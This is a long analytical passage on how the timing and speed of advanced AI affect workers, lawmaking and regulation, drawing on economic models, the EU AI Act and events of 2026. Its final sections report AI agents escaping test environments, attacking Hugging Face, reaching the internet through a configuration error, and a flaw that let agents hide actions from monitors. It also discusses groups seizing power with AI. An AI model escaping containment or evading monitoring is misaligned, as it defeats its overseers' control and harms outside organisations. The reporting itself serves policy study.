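The best-known case of workers waiting decades to share in the gains from new technology comes from the British Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimates that output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only about 12 per cent. After 1840 wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen argues that the new industries needed a lot of capital, so profits took a larger share of income until investment caught up. Gregory Clark has estimated a larger rise in wages, so the pause may have been milder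 than Allen thinks.

Even if Allen is right, this is weak evidence that speed was the problem. The pause lasted about sixty years, twice as long as many careers, so gradual change evidently doesn't guarantee that workers share the gains. A tax that slowed automation for a decade might have done little for a weaver in 1800.

Chinese imports grew much faster. David Autor and his colleagues, whose estimates Lehr and Restrepo use, compared American workers in industries that faced this competition with similar workers in industries that did not. Between 1992 and 2007, the average exposed worker lost about half a year's pay relative to the others. The two groups' incomes had not been diverging before 1991, so it is more likely that imports caused the loss. The study is good evidence that people change jobs slowly, as all of these models assume. But it doesn't compare a fast shock with a slow one,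 so the evidence that slower automation would benefit workers still comes from the models.

The clearest warning about AI concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen report that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find a similar loss of jobs across the workforce. This is the pattern to expect if firms shrink by not replacing people who leave. In the insurance example, gradual automation leads to only four layoffs, but the other 26 jobs disappear because nobody hires new clerks. Slower automation may therefore protect people who already have jobs better than people looking for their first one, unless those jobseekers find out early enough to train for something else.

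Other causes could explain at least part of the gap. American interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. Both changes hit young programmers, whose jobs are also among the most exposed to AI. The original 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firms, which rules out the possibility that exposed workers just had employers in trouble, but those employers may still have cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap also began in late 2022, when very few firms were using AI for much.

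The evidence on wages is no clearer. Chen compared 22 broad groups of occupations and found that pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But pay in those occupations had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official pay records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. If the gap for young Americans closes as technology companies start hiring again, AI was probably not its main cause, but AI is more likely to be a cause if the gap widens in occupations such as customer service, where the pandemic hiring boom was smaller.

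## How laws and public institutions respond to faster change

Taxing automation, paying for retraining and supplementing displaced workers' wages all require laws. Governments have to write and pass these laws, then hire staff to carry them out. If advanced AI arrives ten years early, how much harm it does depends partly on whether governments also act sooner, and on who gains power before they act.

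### Cultural lag

The sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922) for the delay between a new technology and the customs and laws that suit it. One of his main examples was factory accidents. By the 1870s machines were injuring many American workers, but an injured worker still had to sue and prove the employer had been careless. Most states introduced automatic compensation only in the 1910s, about forty years later. Germany had similar machines but introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, so the length of the lag depends on politics as well as technology.

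If a technology arrives earlier, whether the law takes longer to catch up depends on what prompts the law to change. Suppose American factories had mechanised twenty years sooner. If states passed compensation laws because injuries had been mounting for forty years, those laws would also have come twenty years sooner. But if the laws had to wait for the unions and reforming politicians of the 1900s, they would still have come in the 1910s, and workers would have gone without compensation for sixty years instead of forty.

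### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why passing laws sooner isn't always better. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. In the early 1900s, for example, a British Royal Commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people find out what harm a technology does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

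Suppose schools start using AI tutors in 2040. After four years, exam results show that pupils who use them read less well. After ten years, half of schools no longer have teachers who could manage without the tutors. The government has six years, from 2044 to 2050, when it knows about the harm and can still withdraw the tutors fairly easily. If the tutors arrive in 2030 and spread at the same speed, it still has six years, from 2034 to 2040, but officials lack whatever researchers would have learned about children and AI during the 2030s.

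If the tutors arrive in 2030 and spread twice as fast, half of schools depend on them by 2035, and the government has only one year to respond. Faster adoption can reveal some harms sooner, because a fault that affects one lesson in ten million will show up earlier if more pupils use the tutor. But a reading problem takes years to develop in each child, however many children use the tutor. Rapid adoption is therefore especially risky when the harm is slow to appear.

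Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be harmful. A government could require every school to keep some teachers who can work without AI, even before it knows what might go wrong.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could soon fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Total human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. At early 2025 rates, AI's research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold each year and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect while AI does a small share of research, but it would have a very large effect once AI did as much as people.

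Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. In their cautious scenario, once AI's research effort matches people's, it grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, research effort would still be about a thousand times what is needed.

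MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument could still hold if they were far off about how much thinking AI will do, but it is more sensitive to errors about how much thinking can achieve. A trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, however much thinking AI does. They reply that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slow ones elsewhere. But a century's worth of progress in mathematics wouldn't give parliaments the same problems as the century that produced nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and the internet. Their estimate is therefore more convincing as a warning about particular fields, such as computer security, than as a forecast of how much every institution will have to handle.

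MacAskill and Moorhouse compare living through a century of progress in a decade to living through the last century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect people to make more mistakes, but they don't claim that such rapid progress would be worse overall.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that in some cases people don't need to prepare for the problems AI creates, because future AI could solve them. If AI will soon be much better at discovering drugs, for example, there is little point in paying people to search for them by hand today. They also think most work on nanotechnology can wait.

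Some problems may come before AI that can solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came later. Other problems will come late, but people may have to act on them early. The last major agreement on outer space has lasted almost sixty years with little change, so rules that governments write before anyone can mine asteroids could still apply once mining is possible.

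Rivals may be more willing to agree to share power before they know who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. While neither knows who will win, each may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

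Even if AI can give good advice in time, governments may not use it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American officials doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Changing security and purchasing rules could let officials benefit from AI sooner without speeding up its development.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that an earlier start could help institutions. Suppose AI will bring a century's worth of progress by 2050. If the acceleration starts in 2030 instead of 2040, institutions have to deal with five years' worth of progress every year instead of ten. This resembles Altman's argument about overhang and has the same weakness. If early success attracts enough investment, progress may start sooner and be just as fast.

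### What AI could speed up in government

Suppose a new law takes three years: 12 months for research and drafting, 18 for negotiation and voting, and six to recruit inspectors. If AI makes research and drafting ten times faster, the law still takes about 25 months. AI could also summarise public comments and help train the inspectors, but it can't bring forward an election whose date is fixed by the constitution.

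Negotiation and voting can be quick. In March 2020, the British parliament passed its emergency coronavirus law in less than a week because most members agreed they had to act. When a law takes years, it is often because people want different things, and better analysis may not change what they want.

Distrust between governments can hold up a treaty even when the text is quick to write. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years discussing a ban on nuclear tests, then agreed on a partial ban in less than two weeks in July 1963. It left out underground tests because the three countries couldn't agree on how to check for them. Governments didn't adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it still isn't in force. AI might help by making violations easier to detect, but each government would first have to trust the AI.

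AI could also slow some of this work. In 2017 an American regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Today's language models could make fake comments much harder to recognise.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a useful case because new models kept coming out while legislators worked on it.

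| Date | Step in the law | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | OpenAI's GPT-3 is less than a year old |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | OpenAI released ChatGPT six days earlier |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position | GPT-4 is three months old |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is new |
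| February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses begin | The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model two weeks earlier |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine those makers | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, begin | Not yet known |

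The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The European Commission gained its power to fine makers of general-purpose models almost four years after ChatGPT came out. Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved most of them to December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices will now start in August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay, technical standards weren't ready and some countries hadn't chosen their regulators. Large European companies had also asked for more time.

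The original proposal mostly sorted AI systems by use, with stricter rules for tasks such as choosing job applicants. A chatbot that can do thousands of tasks doesn't fit this scheme well. Governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but their 2022 text left most of the details for later. Parliament added specific duties for general-purpose models in 2023, and the final Act has a chapter on them.

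A later arrival might therefore have lengthened the legal delay, because how well a law fits a new technology depends partly on whether legislators are still writing the law when the technology arrives. If ChatGPT had come out in late 2024, the Act would already have been in force, and legislators would probably have needed to amend it. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties took eight months from proposal to law. If ChatGPT had come out in 2020, the Commission could have covered such models from the start.

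### Italy's four-week ban

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy and restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

The authority could move quickly because it was enforcing an existing privacy law. The Commission had proposed that law in 2012, and it had applied since 2018. Regulators can therefore apply a general law to a technology whenever it arrives, but only to address the harms the law covers. A privacy regulator couldn't, for example, have ordered OpenAI to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

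The ban also gives some evidence on how soon people come to depend on AI. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for ways around the ban rose at the same time. The recovery could mean that programmers didn't yet need ChatGPT very much, or that many of them had found a way to keep using it. If many were still using it, a national ban was already hard to enforce four months after ChatGPT's release.

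### Earlier laws or faster enforcement

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, uses the EU's dates in a simple simulation called SIAM. It compares starting a law earlier with putting it into practice faster. Technology's influence, S, and the law's coverage, I, both rise along S-shaped curves from near 0 to 1. The harm to society is the area between the curves while technology is ahead:

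H = ∫ max(S(t) − I(t), 0) dt

In the model, the law reaches half of its final coverage at time L + D/2, where L is the delay before it starts and D is the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent coverage. Kim sets L at 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's release to the Act's entry into force, and D at two years. Reducing L by one year lowers the modelled harm by 64.2 per cent, while reducing D by one year lowers it by 30.3 per cent.

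The first option does about twice as well because the midpoint is calculated as L + D/2, so cutting L by a year makes the midpoint a full year earlier, while cutting D by a year makes it only six months earlier. The result follows from an assumption about the shape of the curve rather than from evidence about laws. Kim says the figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't predictions.

By the same equations, if AI arrived a year earlier and the law's dates stayed the same, the harm would rise by about 66 per cent. If the law also came a year earlier, the harm wouldn't change. But the simulation assumes that an early law works as well as a late one, which leaves out Collingridge's point that legislators who act early don't yet know what harm to prevent.

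### When temporary power becomes permanent

Institutions themselves may also change while they are catching up. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers how AI could weaken democracy even if people kept control of the technology. He makes the case through a chain of arguments, without a mathematical model, and calls the outcome a tail risk (unlikely but extremely bad).

In Carvalho's scenario, governments want to compete with China and revive economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. With state support, these companies can raise money cheaply and buy other businesses. Once most firms depend on a few AI systems, the owners of those systems can threaten to cut off a company or even a whole country. He accepts that this is less likely if advanced AI turns out to be cheap to build, as DeepSeek's models suggested it might be.

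His argument about workers applies even if there are many AI companies. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly because they feared unrest and needed people to work in their factories. If AI and robots can do the work and suppress protests, elites have less reason to support public schools, welfare or democracy.

Oil-rich countries provide a rough test of what happens to democracy when governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing oil income didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered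 its first big oil field in 1969, and it still is. If existing institutions make the difference, the arrival of advanced AI in 2030 instead of 2040 would be most dangerous for countries where democracy would have become stronger in those ten years, but it might be safer for countries where democracy is in decline.

It also matters whether AI arrives before capable robots. If AI can do office work in 2030 but robots can't replace soldiers, nurses and builders until 2040, governments will still depend on many people during the 2030s. Those people could use their bargaining power to demand safeguards. If AI and robots both arrive in 2040, they won't have that opportunity. Early AI would help in this way only if it didn't also make robots arrive earlier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that it would.

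According to the political scientist Carles Boix, losing parties are less likely to support democracy when the majority's policies are far from what they want, and when they would lose little by imposing another kind of government. AI could make both conditions more likely. If it greatly increased inequality, the majority might vote for much higher taxes on the rich, and automated police could make it easier for the rich to resist. *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, warns of a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy and weaker democracy leads to policies that increase inequality. As with the loops in AI development, whether this one grows or fades depends on how strongly each step affects the next.

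Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to take over institutions. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described a similar process in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), except that the poor held the temporary power, because they could threaten revolution. The rich gave them the vote, which was harder to take back than benefits once the threat had passed. Temporary power can therefore make institutions more or less democratic, depending on who has it.

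Slow procedures for changing the rules can prevent a group with a brief advantage from making it permanent. Hungary's Fidesz party won 53 per cent of the vote in 2010, which gave it two-thirds of the seats in parliament. It passed a new constitution within a year, soon rewrote the electoral law, and won the next three elections, though it also had many supporters. If the old constitution had required a second vote after another election, Fidesz would have had to keep its two-thirds majority to replace it. A government that speeds up all its procedures to keep pace with AI would lose some of this protection.

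### Preparing without knowing the date

*We Must Act Now*, a July 2026 statement by economists, says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". According to MIT's Stone Center, whose co-directors signed it, the statement asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. It doesn't ask for AI development to slow down, as International Business Times UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years* points out.

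Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed the statement, including the left-wing economist Paul Krugman and the right-wing historian Niall Ferguson (Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026)). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026). But the statement is four sentences long and doesn't propose a law, so people who disagree about taxes, welfare or the pace of AI could support it. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where one of the organisers works, calls it one contribution to an unsettled debate.

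Carvalho wants competition law to limit how much of the economy any company controls, even if its prices are low. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, and wants rich countries outside the United States to build their own AI. He thinks governments should act before the people who will gain most from AI know who they are and organise to protect their interests.

Governments can also write laws that take effect when AI reaches a certain level, so that they apply sooner if advanced AI arrives early. The AI Act, for example, presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations needs extra safeguards. But this threshold can become outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 2026 model could match one that needed 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 with only about a ninth as many, and could avoid the rule unless the Commission changed it.

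MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger based on what AI can do, such as automating half of the work of machine learning researchers. Such a trigger wouldn't become outdated in the same way, but it would be much harder to measure. Most of the evidence would come from AI companies, which might have reason to report that they were just below the threshold. Governments would therefore need inspectors who could check the companies' records, and would have to train them before AI reached the threshold.

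## Learning by deploying and learning by waiting

Inspectors can only look for dangers that somebody has already recognised. Collingridge pointed out that people often recognise them only after using a technology for some time. This is a reason to release AI early, while it is still weak and few people depend on it. But a release may cause irreversible harm, in which case it would have been better to wait until researchers knew more.

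Learning by doing means finding out about a technology by using it more. Learning by waiting means finding out about it as time passes while use stays the same, for example because researchers invent better tests. If advanced AI arrives early, people can start learning by doing sooner, but they will have had less time for research beforehand.

### A trial or a wait

Suppose a new AI system has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If everyone uses it, a good system produces 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, and a bad one does 50 units of harm in each. If only some people use it, the benefits and harms shrink in proportion. Nobody who starts using it can stop, and units in the second period count as much as units in the first.

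| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it to everyone | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Release it to 10%, which reveals the truth | −0.2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 6.8 |
| Wait, with a half chance of learning the truth | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 | 4 |
| Release it to 10%, which reveals nothing | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The trial does best if it reveals whether the system is safe, because everyone can then adopt a good system, while a bad one harms only the 10 per cent who are stuck with it. Waiting leaves nobody stuck with a bad system, but half the time people still don't know whether the system is safe, so they don't use it. Some harms may appear only at full scale, such as those from millions of AI agents trading with one another. In that case, the trial results in a loss of 0.4 units and people learn nothing from it, so waiting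 is better.

With these numbers, a trial is better than waiting if it has more than about a 61 per cent chance of revealing the truth. Doing both can be better than doing either alone. If a trial and a period of laboratory research each have an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing the truth, the trial alone is worth 3.2 units, the research alone is worth 4, and the two together are worth 5.

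Releasing a weaker version to everyone could serve the same purpose as a small trial. If an earlier model has a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the harms, giving it to everyone also leads to a loss of 0.2 units in the first period. This is the basic case for deploying AI early. But people learn something useful only if the earlier model fails in the same ways as the later one.

### If time does the teaching

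*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies the case where people learn only by waiting. Each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may have a disastrous flaw. If the flaw exists, it appears at a random time that doesn't depend on how many industries use the new technology, and some of those industries can't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes a flaw less likely.

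If the new technology suits every industry equally well, an industry should switch to it when:

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the industry's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the extra output it would get at the moment of switching. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. μ is the chance that the flaw exists, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing flaw appears, and η is the chance that the industry is then stuck. A stuck industry loses the amount in square brackets, which is the future output of the old technology plus any damage beyond the new technology's output. δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

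In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent, and a flaw, if there is one, takes an average of 20 years to appear. Half the industries using the technology would be stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table applies their rule to a world where no disaster happens.

| Years since the technology arrived | Chance that the flaw exists | Industries that should use it if it improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
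|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first few decades, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and delay loses little value if benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them. But industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should adopt sooner if the technology improves faster.

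These periods of 40 to 60 years depend heavily on how soon a flaw would appear. If it took two years on average instead of 20, the same rule would allow every industry to adopt the slower-improving technology within about 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody knows the true values and urge caution in interpreting their conclusions.

In this model the waiting starts when the technology arrives, so if AI came ten years earlier, people would become confident in it ten years earlier, and pass-through would be 100 per cent. But if people learn from research that would happen anyway, they would know less when AI arrived early and would have to wait longer after its arrival.

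Companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using it can slow them down, but a uniform tax can't change the order in which industries adopt it. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so it would adopt early even if it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting less dangerous industries use the technology freely and banning it in the others until a set date. The regulator then has to know in advance which industries are dangerous, which may be what it is waiting to find out.

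### If only use can teach

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people using the technology. If 10 per cent of people use a harmful system, there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone notices the harm before the second period.

Small trials then reveal very little. In the two-period example, a trial with 10 per cent of people that shows no sign of harm lowers the chance that the system is bad only from 20 to 18.4 per cent, and a full release would still lose money on average. At least 20 per cent of people would have to try the system before the absence of harm could justify releasing it to everyone. If nobody can stop using the system, even the best trial, with 40 per cent of people, loses 0.4 units on average, so it is better not to release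 the system at all.

A small change in the odds reverses this answer. If the chance of a bad system is 18 per cent instead of 20, releasing it to about 46 per cent of people gains 1.1 units on average. (These figures come from Gans's payoff equations, because two of the solutions in his January 2024 manuscript contain slips in the algebra.)

The answer also changes if people can stop using a bad system. Releasing the technology to everyone at once then loses 2 units in the first period but gains 8 in the second, for a net gain of 6. Gans works out how learning by doing and what he calls lab learning, which needs no release, each affect the best amount of early use, compared with a world where nobody can learn anything. An optimist here is someone who would release the technology even without learning more.

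| | People can stop using it | People can't stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Release faster | Optimists release more slowly; pessimists may release faster |
| Lab learning | No change | Optimists release more slowly; pessimists don't change |

Gans thinks laboratories are good at finding direct harms but poor at finding those that depend on how people react. A laboratory can check whether a chatbot solves homework problems correctly, but it can't easily find out whether pupils will lose interest in school once they all have chatbots. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

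In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This doesn't fit well with his model, in which a small trial reveals little. The advice makes more sense if a few users can reveal most of what matters.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) make that assumption in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their main model, a developer can learn as much from releasing a product to a small group as from releasing it to a large one, and can withdraw the product afterwards. A tiny trial is therefore always better than no trial. They allow for effects that change over time, so a successful test reduces uncertainty without removing it.

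The developer's interests match society's for very safe products, which it should release, and for very uncertain ones, which it should test. For products in between, society would be better off with a test, but the developer releases them immediately because it ignores most of the harm to other people. Taxes may not solve this, because a developer can't pay for damage far beyond its revenue. If the government instead taxes expected harm, it also has to account for what the developer believes, which the developer has reason to misreport.

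Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a regulator that can order tests and block a release. Society might even want a more ambitious product than the company would build, because a regulator could test it and withdraw it if it turned out badly. But companies may still build products that are too risky. A regulator could threaten to reject everything except the ideal product, but once a company had built something else that did more good than harm, the regulator would want to approve it.

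The right assumption probably depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model explains how to make a poison, but slow damage to children's reading from AI tutors would appear only as children used them.

### A speed limit that moves

Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo studied learning by doing in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). They recommended combining a fixed tax with a limit on use that changes as the regulator learns. Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), adds learning by waiting. Its model allows for side effects that appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough, like the damage to children's reading.

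Their policy is an adaptive cap, which works like this:

1. The regulator decides how far it would scale up the technology in this period if it ran the company itself, given what it knows.
2. It forbids the company to go any further, but charges nothing for staying within the limit.
3. In the next period, it uses whatever people have learned from use and from the passage of time to set a new cap.

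In the two-period example, if a 10 per cent trial reveals whether the system is good or bad, the regulator sets the first cap at 10 per cent. It then raises the cap to 100 per cent if the system is good and leaves it at 10 per cent otherwise. The cap never falls, because the model assumes that nobody can reverse a technology's use.

The company may know more than the regulator, care less about harm to others, or gain an unusually large share of the benefits. The regulator doesn't know how much any of this affects the company's choices. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case than the cap. If the company knows nothing extra and goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway. If the company stops short, it probably has bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since the company is more willing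 to take risks than society, society is at least as well off when the company stops.

The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon. If the regulator also paid the company to go right up to the cap, it might later prefer to cancel the payments so that a company with bad news would be freer to stop. The company could anticipate this and might change its behaviour to influence the new policy.

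Waiting can give people time both to find out whether a technology is safe and to make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo's approach still works if a bad technology can become good over time, for example because researchers develop a vaccine against an engineered virus. They assume that such fixes become harder as the technology spreads.

The theorems assume a regulator that can measure how far a company has scaled up its technology and stop it from going further. In the model, scale is a single number. For a real AI system, it could mean users, computing power or abilities, and a company could keep one of these low while another grew. The model also has only one company. If there were several, a cap on one wouldn't stop its competitors, and each might wait for another to run the first risky trial. If people could easily stop using the technology, the regulator could let it spread faster.

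In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, Koh and Sanguanmoo looked back at a 2023 open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. They thought the call now seemed premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI tried a gradual release long before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It feared people would use the model for fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. This caution was sensible, because nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded.

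*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by OpenAI and outside researchers, reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. A detector could recognise the full model's writing with about 95 per cent accuracy. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though this may have been partly because the model wasn't yet good enough to be worth misusing.

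The staged release delayed the official full model by nine months, but Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their own full-sized version before then, in August. A single company can't extend the period of learning for long if others can copy its work cheaply.

GPT-2 also shows the limits of learning from weak systems. It could write text but couldn't carry out tasks on a computer, so researchers could use it to study fake news but not how a group of capable agents would act with access to a network.

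### Restricted access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was very good at finding flaws in software, and the organisations could use it to repair important programs before attackers had similar AI. This fits Koh and Sanguanmoo's point about making a technology safer over time, because each repair reduces the harm that a later release can do.

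Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full abilities in computer security. The company could release the rest of the model more widely in September, so ordinary users didn't have to wait for the most dangerous abilities to become safe.

Restricted access delays legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. A small hospital may have software as vulnerable as a bank's but is less likely to get early access. Restriction also limits what can be learned, because the selected users differ from everyone else. Security experts can find out how well a model repairs software, but little can be learned from their use about how criminals would get around its safeguards or how ordinary people would come to depend on it.

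### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that covered only public deployment wouldn't have prevented it. The incident also makes learning by doing harder to distinguish from lab learning, because a laboratory test harmed people outside the laboratory. OpenAI learned that it couldn't rely on its existing barriers to contain its agents. A later review led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

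On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, attributed the change of pace to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of danger in computer security. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause, which covered training for deployment. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

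The improvements didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported later that month.

OpenAI learned a good deal in those 11 days by testing its systems rather than simply waiting. It had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software and errors in the company's systems, and some of them escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and blocked internet access before it resumed training. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

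One of the flaws was in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data, so people outside OpenAI benefited from the work too. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying mistake in February but had not yet released a new version. A pause that also banned tests with capable agents might have left this flaw, and some of OpenAI's own, undiscovered.

The Straits Times reported that two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes. The 11 days therefore gave OpenAI time to fix known problems, but they are weak evidence that its most advanced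 models were safe by October.

### Calls for a slower pace

Before the September escape, companies had already begun to discuss slowing down together. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race when drivers slow down behind a safety car, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do so. People were discussing the idea of "pacing the frontier", a White House plan to check advanced models before wide release, and Hassabis's proposal for an industry body to test them.

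Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) warned that putting this agreement into practice would be harder. OpenAI's next pause began eight days after the essay, but it was a response to the escape. The essay made the companies' views clearer, but there is little evidence that it alone delayed any model.

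On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that no incident had forced. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. This gives the company some time to discover a problem before the model can affect its successors.

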